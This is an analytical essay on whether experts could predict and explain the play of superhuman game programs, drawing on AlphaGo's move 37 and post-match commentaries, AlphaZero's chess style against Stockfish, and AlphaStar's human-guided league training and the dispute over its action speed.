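Some of AlphaGo's moves were predictable. One of its creators said that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with", according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, but this is an exaggeration if taken literally. AlphaGo learned from human games, and Baker and Fan write that it usually plays the standard corner sequences. In the fifth game in Seoul, Lee played the opening up to move 16 unusually fast, as if he had prepared it and anticipated AlphaGo's replies. Fan's commentary on that game, *Challenge Match*, also mentions several points where professionals and AlphaGo preferred the same move.

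The policy network that predicted 57.0% of strong players' moves was large and took about 55 milliseconds per position. AlphaGo also used a much cruder move predictor to play fast games to the finish during its search. This predictor looked mainly at small local patterns and took 2 microseconds, but it still predicted the human's move 24.2% of the time. Both figures are for human moves, and Silver and colleagues don't report how often people could predict AlphaGo's.

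Nearly all commentators on the fifth game thought that if Lee had played a certain alternative at move 43, AlphaGo would have answered with a double hane, an aggressive way of bending around the opponent's stones twice in a row. AlphaGo's data showed that its search favoured a simple extension at the time. This is only a partial check of the forecast, because Lee didn't play the alternative, and Fan concedes that AlphaGo might have chosen differently if he had.

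A few moves like this can matter a lot. Silver and colleagues compared policy networks of different sizes, playing without search. The smallest predicted 54.6% of human moves and won 36% of its games against the network from the Fan Hui match. A larger one predicted 55.9% and won 67%. The gain of 1.3 percentage points in prediction presumably came with so many more wins because some of the extra correct moves came at critical moments.

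DeepMind later stopped training on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares a network trained to imitate people with one trained through self-play. The self-play network predicted human professionals' moves less often but played better. According to *AlphaGo*, a list of the program's games and results, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that played in Seoul 100–0 after three days of training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 after 40 days.

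A program weaker than strong humans can improve by learning to move more like them, but once it is stronger than they are, it has to depart from their habits in places. Spectators who rely on those habits will then predict its moves less accurately as it improves, even as they predict outcomes more accurately. This supports the argument that a stronger player's moves are harder to predict, but the spectators' accuracy falls gradually, because a network that matches human moves less often can still match many of them.

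### Explanations of move 37

In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, written on the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) explained move 37 as part of a longer plan. AlphaGo had already broken convention twice. At move 13 it played at the top, although professionals would always have extended at the bottom first. Move 15 was a peep, a threat to cut through the opponent's stones, which players usually save until much later. Kierulf argued that moves 29 and 37 made the early peep work, and he noted that AlphaGo, playing Black, ended up with ten points of territory in that area.

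This explanation is more specific than most explanations of the move, since anyone can count the territory. But it doesn't show how many points Black would have had after Redmond's more normal move. Go Magic's broader account credits the stone with connecting distant parts of the board, supporting several weak groups and preparing later attacks. Both explanations give the move a purpose after the fact, but neither would help a player decide when to try a fifth-line shoulder hit.

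Fan also explains AlphaGo's surprising moves more generally. In a July 2016 talk reported by the American Go E-Journal, he said that AlphaGo looks for the best move regardless of what books and teachers call good or bad. In his commentary on the self-play game, he writes that it lacks a "layer of human prejudice". This would be a fair description of AlphaGo Zero, but the AlphaGo that played Lee did have human habits, because its policy network learned from human games and rated move 37 as a 1 in 10,000 choice. The search found the move despite those habits. Fan's explanation also fits any unconventional move equally well, including a blunder.

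### Commentaries with AlphaGo's data

In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries by Fan and two world champions, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, reports that the commentaries cover the five games against Lee and three that AlphaGo had played against itself shortly before the match. The commentators had a better basis for explaining the moves because they could see AlphaGo's estimates of its chances of winning and some of the lines it had expected.

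The self-play games are useful because AlphaGo plays both sides and one of them loses. A commentator therefore can't assume that a strange move was good just because AlphaGo played it, or explain the result by saying that the winner understood the game better.

In the third of these games, White's strange 20th move was a stone placed directly against Black's stone in the corner. Fan gives several lines of play to show why the obvious replies are poor for Black. In one, Black gets a lot of territory but has a badly placed stone on the third line, while White's extension along the left side also attacks. Fan then checks the result with *tewari*, a method of reordering the moves so they are easier to compare with standard ones. In the new order, two of Black's moves are clearly in the wrong direction.

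A reader who disagrees can look for a better reply for Black. The three commentators looked for one, found many complications and reached no definite conclusion about the move. In his summary of the game, Fan writes only that the move was inspiring and that they couldn't be sure it was good.

They came closer to an answer on move 136, where White seemed to give away points. After several hours, they explained the move as preparation for a later connection between White's stones on the left and right. Then Zhou found a reply for Black that would break the connection and capture three white stones, and the explanation briefly seemed wrong. They kept looking and found that White could use the doomed stones to force gains elsewhere and still come out ahead.

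Their final account of move 136 differed from the one they first believed because the variations had given Zhou something specific to refute.

The commentators also criticised White's move 126, calling it a mistake because it definitely lost territory. At move 34, White had invaded at the bottom instead of extending at the top, a choice Fan says one would never see between professionals. The commentators found some merit in it, but Zhou insisted that he would have extended.

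After 83 moves, Gu and Zhou thought White was far ahead and called the game totally one-sided, but AlphaGo estimated White's chance of winning at only 51.5%. By move 106, it estimated Black's chance at 56%. White then recovered and won, so the champions had picked the eventual winner, but the game was closer than they had thought.

#### Two moves in the fifth game

AlphaGo's 40th move in the fifth game against Lee was a jump towards the centre. Fan writes that nobody had imagined it but everyone agreed it was right once they saw it. He explains that the jump loosely connects White's groups on the left and right, limits Black at the top and starts to surround the centre, but he doesn't compare it with other moves. He and his colleagues also knew that AlphaGo had won. Their agreement is some evidence that strong players can recognise a good move they would not have found, but it would be better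 evidence if they had judged the move without knowing who played it or who won.

Later in the game, AlphaGo played an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that let one of its own groups die. This looked to the commentators like a repeat of the disaster in game four. Fan checked the data and found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had hardly changed. He points to the next move, an attack at the bottom that would have failed earlier but now worked because Black's best defence would let White bring the dead stones back to life. By move 68, AlphaGo's estimate was above 70%.

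This explanation includes a line of play that strong players can check, and it makes sense of a move that looked absurd. But it doesn't show that letting the group die was the best choice. Fan says that the attack may have been the compensation AlphaGo wanted and that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to win the game at once. Google also reported that an early move in this game, perhaps the same one, looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective.

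An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that the move was good, either. In game four, the estimate stayed high for several moves after AlphaGo's real mistake. In game five, it stayed high and AlphaGo won. That makes Fan's explanation more plausible, but AlphaGo may still have made an error that Lee failed to punish.

### The opening novelties

AlphaGo's new openings are easier to test than move 37 because similar positions come up in many games. In May 2017, Redmond reviewed one of AlphaGo Master's online games and picked out an early invasion of the 3-3 point as its most shocking move, according to American Go E-Journal's *AGA Master Review Series, Game 36* (2017). Baker and Fan had published their explanation of the idea a month earlier.

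A player can use this explanation in another game because it identifies which textbook exchanges to leave out to give the opponent less influence. Nothing else in Baker and Fan's article comes as close to a transferable explanation. They mention that at least one professional had already tried the invasion in an official game. A better test than such imitation would be whether players who had read the explanation also knew when *not* to invade.

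The explanation of AlphaGo's version of the Magic Sword, a famously complicated corner sequence, is harder to learn from. White gives up access to the outside in return for territory, and Black gets a powerful wall. Most players would refuse this trade as White. Baker and Fan argue that White's next moves show that the wall is less valuable than it looks, and that White may even be able to attack it. A player can learn from this what to aim for after the sequence, but not how to recognise a weak wall.

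The six stones along the second line are even harder to learn from. They gave AlphaGo only four points of territory, while White gained strength and influence. A player who fully accepts Baker and Fan's explanation still has no way to tell when to play along the second line again. Most players will probably choose better moves by following the old saying that the second line brings only defeat than by imitating AlphaGo's exception to it.

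In his interview with Lantz, Nate Morse draws a more general lesson from AI openings, which is that any standard sequence can be worth stopping early if the rest of the board makes another move more valuable. This would apply to the 3-3 invasion, AlphaGo's early departure from the bottom at move 13 against Lee, and the invasion that Zhou would not have played. The lesson gives players a new kind of move to look for, but it doesn't help them with the hard decision of whether to continue or stop.

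### Slack moves

AlphaGo often gave away points late in games it was winning. Go players call such moves slack. Commentators would have taken them for carelessness if Lee had played them, but in AlphaGo's case a simple explanation is that its training ignored the margin of victory.

In an extreme example from May 2017, five leading Chinese professionals played as a team against AlphaGo in Wuzhen. Near the end, they tried a tricky move that might have gained them one or two points, and AlphaGo let them gain far more. According to the list of AlphaGo's games, AlphaGo was so far ahead that this made no difference. It won when the professionals resigned.

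AlphaGo Master's 60 online games around New Year 2017, all of which it won, also fit this explanation. Fourteen went to a final count, and Master won those by a median of only 2.5 points and at most 7.5. This isn't proof, because players who are far behind usually resign, so the figures leave out the largest margins. Still, anyone who judged Master's strength by these margins would have thought that several of the professionals had nearly beaten it.

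The common explanation for AlphaGo's slack moves, that it was playing safe, is right in some positions. If giving up three points removes the opponent's last chance to start a fight, a program trained only to win should give them up. But when every reasonable move wins almost every time, the program gains nothing by playing safe, and its training gives it no basis for choosing between those moves. It may then give away points for no benefit. The points AlphaGo gave away in Wuzhen look more like this second case.

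In either case, the explanation helps people predict what sort of move AlphaGo will play in games they haven't seen, though not the exact move. Slack moves should appear when it is well ahead and be much rarer when the game is close. They should also be less common in a program whose training rewards the size of the win.

White's move 126 in the self-play game lost points when AlphaGo's estimates had White slightly behind. AlphaGo may give up points to protect a safe lead, but White had no such lead, so the commentators had good reason to call the move a mistake.

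### Are the explanations only stories?

A sceptic could say that commentators invented reasons for AlphaGo's moves after learning that it had won. The reactions to move 37 fit this description quite well. Experts who had thought the move was an error, or had been relayed incorrectly, were soon praising it, though they had seen no refutation of the moves they would have preferred.

David Wu's later assessment supports part of this view. He says that modern programs' estimates barely change over move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good. Move 37 was good, but it didn't win the game. DeepMind's account from 2016 is consistent with this. The American Go E-Journal reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midpoint of the game. Move 37 came long before that, within the first hour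 of a game that lasted nearly five hours.

This weakens the move as an example of claim (c), that a surprising move should make an observer more confident that the stronger player will win. If other moves were about as good, choosing move 37 did little to improve AlphaGo's chances. It did provide evidence about AlphaGo, because a player that can safely make a move professionals would reject probably judges some positions better than they do. But in March 2016 nobody could be sure that the move was safe. Most of the reason to believe it was came from the result of the game and, later, AlphaGo's other results.

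KataGo's agreement is better evidence that the move was sound. KataGo is a different program and far stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee, although the two learned in similar ways and could share a mistaken preference. Its agreement doesn't support any particular explanation of the move, because KataGo could choose the same point even if Kierulf, Go Magic and Fan were all wrong about what the stone was for.

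The sceptic's argument is weaker against the other explanations, because they could turn out to be wrong. Fan, Gu and Zhou left the 20th move of the self-play game undecided, criticised other moves, and changed their explanation of move 136 when Zhou found a problem with it. They would have had no reason to do this if they only wanted to justify the winner's moves. The explanation for slack moves is based on the program's training and can be tested against future games.

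Move 37 may be especially hard to explain because it doesn't lead to a capture or any other clear gain. Wu says that the likely continuations are obvious to a good player, but that it is hard to judge whether the resulting positions will be good for Black over the next 50 to 100 moves. A commentator can therefore show what is likely to follow the move, and a sceptic can accept every line and still disagree about who is better off. Wu doubts that any practical explanation in words would do more than stop people asking.

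This fits Morse's view, ten years later, that KataGo's advantage over Shin was in judgement rather than calculation. Lee seems to have drawn the opposite lesson from AlphaGo. According to Fan, Lee said after the match that he would stop relying on feeling and "focus on precise calculation". Fan thinks this may explain the nine-game winning streak that followed. It may well have helped Lee against other people, but if Wu and Morse are right, more calculation would not have led him to move 37.

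Wu thinks some professionals today might find the move natural. They have spent years practising with programs that play this way and correct their mistakes, so they may have developed a feel for such positions. He doesn't think that feel would have come mainly from reasons they could put into words.

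## Chess: AlphaZero's style and how grandmasters explained it

Chess players could describe much of AlphaZero's play in existing chess terms, whereas Go players had struggled to explain the purpose of AlphaGo's move 37. But AlphaZero's next plan could still surprise a grandmaster who knew its games well.

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games, so it began by moving at random. Random play rarely leads to checkmate, so almost all the early games were drawn under the rule that stops a game after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Occasional accidental wins gave the network its first evidence about which positions were good, as Sadler and Regan (2019) explain in *Game Changer*. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, wrote the book with DeepMind's cooperation.

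AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, taking about 40 milliseconds over each move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. It improved this quickly partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating the games.

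### Two matches against Stockfish

DeepMind reported a first match in its 2017 preprint and a second, much longer one in *Science*.

| | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Thinking time | 1 minute for every move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
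| Stockfish's memory for analysed positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, thought the first result meant little. Doggers prints his objections in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it spend longer on critical moves, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. The version of Stockfish used was a year old, and it ran with far more threads than anyone had properly tested and too little memory for them. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

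The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained about the hardware, comparing the match to a Google supercomputer playing against his laptop. That was partly a misunderstanding, because AlphaZero needed thousands of chips only for training and played on a single machine with four chips.

The second match removed most of Romstad's objections, and his forecast was right. Draws rose from 72% to 84% of the games, and AlphaZero's lead shrank from about 100 rating points to about 50. AlphaZero still won under the fairer conditions, and it also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, a stored library of good first moves. The book helped Stockfish, which then won a substantial number of games as White, according to Pete (2018) in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. AlphaZero lost some of those games because DeepMind had made it vary its first moves at random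 so that it wouldn't keep repeating the same game.

AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. McGourty (2018) reports in *AlphaZero really is that good* that Stockfish outscored AlphaZero only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of Stockfish's time. This also answers much of Nakamura's complaint, since cutting AlphaZero's time to a tenth is much like running it on a machine a tenth as fast.

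Although AlphaZero was clearly the stronger player, the best forecast for any single game of the second match was a draw. AlphaZero won 15.5% of the games, drew 83.9% and lost 0.6%. If those chances applied independently to every game, it would win a ten-game match about 79% of the time, tie 19% and lose 1%, and it would win a 100-game match more than 99.9% of the time. So at this level of chess, claim (a), that the result is predictable, holds for long matches, but for one game we can safely predict only that AlphaZero won't lose.

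### The queen in the corner

Chess players name a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side. Black's king usually shelters near g8. AlphaZero often advanced White's pawn from h2 to h6, where it took away a square next to the king.

In one game from the first match, which Sadler and Regan call "Risky rooks", AlphaZero combined the pawn march with sacrifices and restricted the enemy pieces. *Game changer* (Keene, 2019), a chess column in The Spectator, gives all the moves. AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn in the opening. On moves 21 and 22 it put a rook on d6 and then on f6, deep in Black's position, where less valuable pieces can normally chase a rook away. On move 26 it exchanged the dark-squared bishops. Keene explains that this made it harder for Black to drive the rooks out, since d6 and f6 are both dark squares. AlphaZero also advanced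 its rook's pawn, which reached h6 on move 42.

Stockfish took a second pawn with its queen on move 44. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and Stockfish withdrew the queen to h8, the corner square beside its own king. Sadler and Regan call this a strange move, but Stockfish's one minute of thinking time doesn't explain it, because Sadler's chess programs still choose it after six hours or more of analysis.

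AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight, Black's last active piece, and placed its other rook on f6. That left the black queen two legal moves. It could move to g7, where the pawn on h6 would capture it, or take the protected rook and be recaptured. By the usual piece values, Black had 25 points of material and White had 21, but nine of Black's points were the queen. Without it, White led 21 to 16.

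AlphaZero still had to keep its queen near the rook to protect it. It advanced another pawn to g5 to protect the rook instead, then sent the queen to win a pawn on the far side of the board. Stockfish gave up its queen for the rook and resigned on move 60.

Stockfish's evaluations were slow to reflect this kind of danger. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who looked at the first games when DeepMind published them, told Doggers that Stockfish's evaluation would show nothing wrong for about 20 moves before its position collapsed. *AlphaZero vs the Drawn Evaluation* describes one game in which AlphaZero had given up several pawns. At move 38 Stockfish evaluated White as ahead by a fifth of a pawn, practically a draw, but five moves later Stockfish's position was lost.

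Later analysis with stronger programs suggests that a good enough defender can often survive this style of play. *A model Grunfeld for White* (Sadler, 2021) analyses a game in which the program Komodo beat another program, Igel, very much in AlphaZero's manner. Komodo advanced the rook's pawns on both sides of the board, cramped Black's pieces and sacrificed a rook for a bishop. When Sadler had the 2021 versions of Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero play out positions from this game, they found ways for Black to reach endgames it could hold. None of these was obvious, and White still won in several other lines. AlphaZero's attacks probably looked harder to resist against the Stockfish of 2016 than they would against the best programs now.

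Those programs have also become more like AlphaZero. *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a report on a later computer championship, mentions a game in which Stockfish itself put a pawn on h6. According to Lichess, Stockfish 16.1 dropped its hand-written evaluation altogether and relies on neural networks instead.

### Old themes, different weights

Sadler and Regan had access to unpublished games and evaluations from DeepMind, whose researchers also ran test positions for them. They sorted AlphaZero's play into themes, such as outposts (secure squares for a piece in enemy territory), mobility, advancing the rook's pawn, and sacrifices for time and space. They explain each theme through annotated games and often add a similar game between human players.

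In one of these, from 2007, Magnus Carlsen pushed his rook's pawn against Vasily Ivanchuk on moves 15 and 16. He then exchanged the rooks and put a bishop on f6, one of the weakened dark squares around Black's king. Ivanchuk had to loosen his defences, and Carlsen's queen switched to the other side of the board and won a piece. The rook on f6 in "Risky rooks" reminded Sadler of a game from 2000, in which Judit Polgar put her queen on the same square and paralysed her opponent's king and rook.

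AlphaZero sometimes chose the exact move that a person had once proposed. This is a closer parallel than a mere resemblance, which could be found for almost any move because the record of human chess is so large. In one line of the French Defence, nearly everybody had moved a knight towards the centre on move 12, and hardly anyone had thought the alternative worth trying. AlphaZero moved the same knight to the edge of the board, which *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* identifies as an unexplored idea of the Soviet grandmaster David Bronstein.

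What AlphaZero changed was how much such ideas counted and when to use them. The Stockfish of 2016 scored a position with a weighted sum,

v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

where each φ measures a feature, such as material or mobility, and each w is its weight. Sadler and Regan print the list for a sample position. White is 52 units behind in material, 79 ahead in king safety and 4 behind in mobility, and with all the other items the total comes to −8.

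Matthew Lai of DeepMind told them why such a formula tends to undervalue activity. Mobility matters enormously in some positions and hardly at all in others. A large weight would make the formula wrong wherever mobility didn't matter, so the programmers kept the weight small everywhere. A neural network can let one feature change the value of another, so in principle it can count a queen as nine points in most positions and as almost nothing on h8 behind a rook on f6. Lai adds that AlphaZero maximises its expected score, so nothing in its training requires it to keep material level.

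Lai's account explains well how a program could come to play like this, but it doesn't establish that AlphaZero's network works that way. Sadler and Regan concede that the network's judgements remain "a bit of a mystery", and David Silver told them the network might use features that people would find hard to interpret. Researchers later searched the network for concepts that players would recognise, and for new ones to teach to grandmasters.

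Sadler and Regan suspect that AlphaZero's search also shaped its style. Stockfish values a position by the best line it has found for both sides, while AlphaZero averages over all the lines it has examined, giving more weight to those it has visited more. Suppose one side can hold a position with a single precise sequence and loses after everything else. Stockfish rates the position as equal once it finds that sequence, but AlphaZero's average leans towards the attacker as long as many of the lines it visits are bad for the defender. A program that averages may therefore steer towards positions where the opponent has many chances to go wrong, which people might describe as intuition.

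In his *Science* editorial *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, Garry Kasparov (2018) wrote that programs usually reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers, but AlphaZero programs itself, so its style "reflects the truth". He also admitted he was pleased that this style was dynamic and open, like his own.

His first point is partly right, since nobody at DeepMind told AlphaZero that a pawn was worth sacrificing for activity, but his conclusion goes too far. Most experts believe that perfect play from both sides leads to a draw, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues note in *Science*. If they are right, a quiet move and a wild one that both keep the draw are equally correct, and the truth about chess can't explain a program's preference for one of them. That preference has to come from something else, perhaps the program's search or the mistakes that copies of itself made during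 training. The games that Kasparov admired were also all against one opponent, Stockfish, which tended to take pawns.

### Human openings without human games

Many of AlphaZero's openings were familiar to human players, even though it learned them through self-play. Silver and colleagues checked the 12 openings that each appeared more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero found all 12 during self-play and played each one often at some stage of its training.

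Lai says that AlphaZero often dropped familiar variations later in training because it had found ways to beat them. The Berlin Defence survived. McGourty reports that it was the most common opening position in AlphaZero's self-play both after four hours, when AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, and at the end of training. Vladimir Kramnik had prepared the Berlin for his 2000 match against Kasparov, but AlphaZero arrived at it without seeing either player's games.

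Someone with an ordinary book of openings could therefore have predicted AlphaZero's first few moves far better than chance. The method didn't guarantee this. In shogi, AlphaZero often played one of the two most popular human openings but rarely the other, which it avoided from the first move. The shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu observed that it would even move its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory, and somehow stay in control (quoted in Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018).

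Familiar positions also made it easier for the grandmasters to explain AlphaZero's play. Kramnik noticed how much he had relied on them when he worked with DeepMind on new versions of chess, including one without castling, the move that shelters the king behind its pawns. DeepMind retrained AlphaZero for each set of rules. "After three moves you simply don't know what to do," Kramnik said, and he compared the feeling to being a child. The pieces and the aim of the game hadn't changed, but he no longer had a lifetime of similar positions to compare the new ones with.

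### Forecasting the style and forecasting the moves

Before December 2017, most people who thought about the future of computer chess would have predicted its style wrongly. Kasparov recalls the conventional wisdom that machines would approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring, usually ending in draws.

The second half of this forecast was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Most of the 1,000 games against Stockfish were draws, and Lai says that AlphaZero drew more than 90% of its games against itself at tournament speed. DeepMind and Sadler picked out the games that made AlphaZero famous, and probably few spectators watched the hundreds of draws. The first half was wrong, at least about the games that people have studied. Silver, Hubert and colleagues quote Sadler as saying that AlphaZero imposed its style "across a very wide range of positions and openings", so the attacking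 play wasn't confined to a few brilliant wins.

Knowing the training method would have helped only a little. A forecaster in early 2017 who knew that AlphaGo readily gave away points in Go might have guessed that a chess version wouldn't hold on to material for its own sake. But that forecaster could not have said how often piece activity is worth a pawn, because that is a fact about chess, and people had been arguing over it for a century.

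AlphaZero's general tendencies became much easier to predict once there were games to study. Anyone who had studied the ten games from 2017 could have correctly expected more sacrifices, more trapped pieces and more cramping advanced pawns in 2018. Spectators of computer chess had already nicknamed these pawns "fawn pawns" when Leela Chess Zero began to use them. Pete points out that AlphaZero and Leela seem to have learned the idea independently.

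Individual plans were harder to predict. In a 2018 game that Sadler and Regan call "Endgame class", AlphaZero had Black and a pawn far up the board on a3. Sadler, who by then had some experience of AlphaZero's play, expected it to exchange a bishop for White's knight, leaving each side with one bishop, on squares of opposite colours. The guess was sensible, because AlphaZero favoured such positions so strongly that the book has a chapter on them. Instead AlphaZero let the knight capture the a3-pawn, which Sadler had considered one of Black's best assets. While the knight was busy, AlphaZero advanced its pawns on the other side and shut White's king into the corner. It won 25 moves later with a pawn that White could not stop.

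Sadler's forecast failed even though he had identified a real tendency in AlphaZero's play. Another tendency, towards restricting the enemy king, pointed to a different plan, and his list of themes had no rule for choosing between them. He still thinks his own plan probably wasn't bad. His explanation of AlphaZero's plan is better supported than a story made up after the game, because he tried a natural improvement for White on move 40 and found, with engine help, that White would still have been in trouble.

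AlphaZero's own network had a similar difficulty in "Exactly how to attack", another 2018 game. AlphaZero, as White, had sacrificed pawns on the g- and h-columns, and Sadler expected it to line up its pieces there, but it prepared to open the centre instead. Sadler and Regan show how AlphaZero chose its 30th move, starting with the network's probabilities before any search and the estimates after a search of only 64 positions.

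| White's 30th move | Network's probability before search | Expected score after 64 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop to d3 | 29.8% | 60% |
| Bishop to f3 | 18.8% | 65% |
| Pawn to c6 | 16.2% | 77% |
| Pawn to d5 | 10.2% | 87% |

AlphaZero played the pawn to d5 and won. Its network had ranked that move fourth, so a forecaster with a perfect copy of the network but no search would have predicted the wrong move. Naming the network's top four moves, which together had 75% of the probability, would have included the right one.

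The numbers also fit claim (c), that a surprising move from a strong player is good news for that player. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero estimated its expected score at 66%. The move its network had rated unlikely turned out to be the best of the four, and the one it had rated most likely was the worst. At this stage the 87% was based on only about five positions, so the exact figure means little, but much longer searches also chose d5.

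Sadler and Regan chose these games because they were striking, and we can't judge from two missed plans how often an expert would guess right. The grandmaster Ian Nepomniachtchi told Doggers in 2017 that AlphaZero and the older programs would suggest similar moves in most situations. If so, most of AlphaZero's moves were fairly predictable, and the surprises came at the few moments when how it valued activity and material changed its choice of move.

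After drawing with Teimour Radjabov, Carlsen said he had found *Game Changer* inspiring and had asked himself several times during the game how AlphaZero would have handled his position. *Book Review Game Changer My Book of the Year* quotes his answer: it would have pushed the f-pawn two squares, one at a time, and then very slowly prepared to advance the g- and h-pawns. Carlsen played a queen move instead. Because his prediction is specific and concerns a new position, it is a better test of the book's explanations than another annotated win would be. But nobody outside DeepMind can run AlphaZero on the position to check it.

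## StarCraft II and Dota 2: new strategy or faster hands

Carlsen can play any chess move that AlphaZero can, so to use one of its ideas he only has to understand it. A StarCraft II professional may understand AlphaStar's plan and still be unable to carry it out, because it may require giving dozens of soldiers separate orders within a few seconds. So an odd-looking plan may win because of fast execution rather than good strategy.

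### What a forecaster would have to predict

Nobody could sensibly forecast single actions in these games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) reports that AlphaStar chooses among about 10^26 possible actions at each step. In the two Dota 2 games against OG, OpenAI Five had on average between 8,000 and 80,000 actions available per step, depending on the hero. Most of these choices hardly matter, since a hero who walks to a slightly different spot will usually do just as well.

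Even someone with a perfect copy of either network couldn't name the next action with certainty, because the network gives each action a probability and the program draws one at random from those probabilities. This uncertainty comes from chance, so it isn't evidence for claim (b), that a weaker observer can't predict a stronger player's moves. Useful forecasts concern larger choices, such as which soldiers AlphaStar will build or when OpenAI Five's heroes will attack together.

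Hidden information makes the larger choices hard to predict too. StarCraft II players have to start building an army before they have seen the opponent's, and anyone who always builds the same army is easy to counter, so being unpredictable is part of playing well at any level of skill, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind picked MaNa's five different opponents at random from the best mixture of programs it had trained, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), its January post announcing the wins over TLO and MaNa. Even if MaNa had understood the first game completely, he might not have known what to expect in the second.

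### AlphaStar's human start

Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar's network to imitate people by predicting each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They also gave the network a summary of each player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units the player made, so it learned to carry out many different plans instead of one average plan. The network ranked above 84% of human players before any self-play.

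The program then learned from wins and losses, but DeepMind also trained it to stay close to human play. It was penalized whenever its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's, and in some games it received extra reward for following a strategy from a human recording.

Plain self-play can go in circles in a game like this. A program learns to beat its current opponent, forgets how to beat an older one, and may later return to a style it had abandoned. DeepMind's answer was a league with three kinds of player:

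- Main agents try to beat everyone.
- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, much like the attackers that other researchers later trained against KataGo.
- League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league.

In half of its games, a main agent met past members of the league. The chance of meeting each one was proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where x is the main agent's probability of beating that opponent and p is a positive number. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time is 25 times as likely to come up as one it beats 90% of the time. Main agents therefore spent most of these games on the opponents that troubled them. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players.

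In a smaller experiment, with one map and one of the game's three races, Vinyals and colleagues measured how much the human recordings contributed. A program that never acts scores zero on their rating scale.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| The game's own "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Imitator only | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
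| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

A program that started from human play and then trained without being kept close to it was rated only 84 points higher than one that only imitated humans. Most of the later gain came from keeping the program close to human play while it improved. In this experiment, a program trained without human data lost to an opponent meant for beginners, though it might have done better with a much longer run.

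AlphaStar was therefore less free than AlphaGo to surprise people. It had no search like the one that found move 37, so it could discover a new plan only in training, where the penalty discouraged such plans. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post from October, describes this as biasing exploration towards human strategies. DeepMind thought the program would have had almost no chance of finding a good strategy without knowledge of human strategies.

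### Extra workers and sacrificed Oracles

In StarCraft II, workers gather the minerals used to build everything else. Once a base has enough workers, each additional one brings in very little. Programs in AlphaStar's league learned to build more workers than was standard. They also learned to sacrifice two Oracles, fast flying units that are good at killing workers, to disrupt the opponent's economy.

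Both took human ideas further. Players already knew that workers were valuable and already raided them with Oracles, but AlphaStar differed in how many workers it built and how much it gave up for a raid. This fits TLO's comment in January that "AlphaStar takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head," though he also said it had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of.

AlphaStar's extra workers can replace those that die in a raid and move to a new base as soon as it is ready. A surplus therefore makes sense in a league where opponents will sacrifice two Oracles to kill workers. But this doesn't show that the surplus is why AlphaStar beat MaNa. A good test would be to limit AlphaStar to the usual number of workers and count how many more games it lost, and DeepMind doesn't report one.

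The league's history gives some indirect evidence. Early on, its programs favoured quick surprise attacks with gun towers or with soldiers the opponent can't see without special equipment. These attacks usually win at once or leave the attacker behind, and the programs stopped using them as they learned to defend against them. The extra workers appeared later, against better opponents. They were presumably useful against other versions of AlphaStar, which may not raid the way people do.

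AlphaStar's unusual mixtures of units should be interpreted more cautiously. In the league behind the January announcement, DeepMind kept the programs varied by giving them different objectives, which could include building more of a particular unit. A strange army that looked like strategic insight to a spectator might have come from a program that was rewarded for building that unit.

Professionals didn't agree on how strange AlphaStar was. In January, MaNa was impressed by "a very human style of gameplay I wouldn't have expected". By October, when DeepMind had a new version, the professional Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called its play "unimaginably unusual", and MaNa said it had developed strategies different from those of human players, though he could still spot some weaknesses. These comments describe AlphaStar's style but not when another player should try one of its ideas, so they are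 less useful as explanations than Baker and Fan's account of the 3-3 invasion in Go.

### The dispute over speed

DeepMind argued in January that AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa through better decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

Average action rates can hide short bursts of speed. A battle may last only a few seconds, and the number of useful orders each side gives in that time matters far more than the average for the whole game. Five days after publishing the figures, DeepMind clarified that TLO's total was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than either player's.

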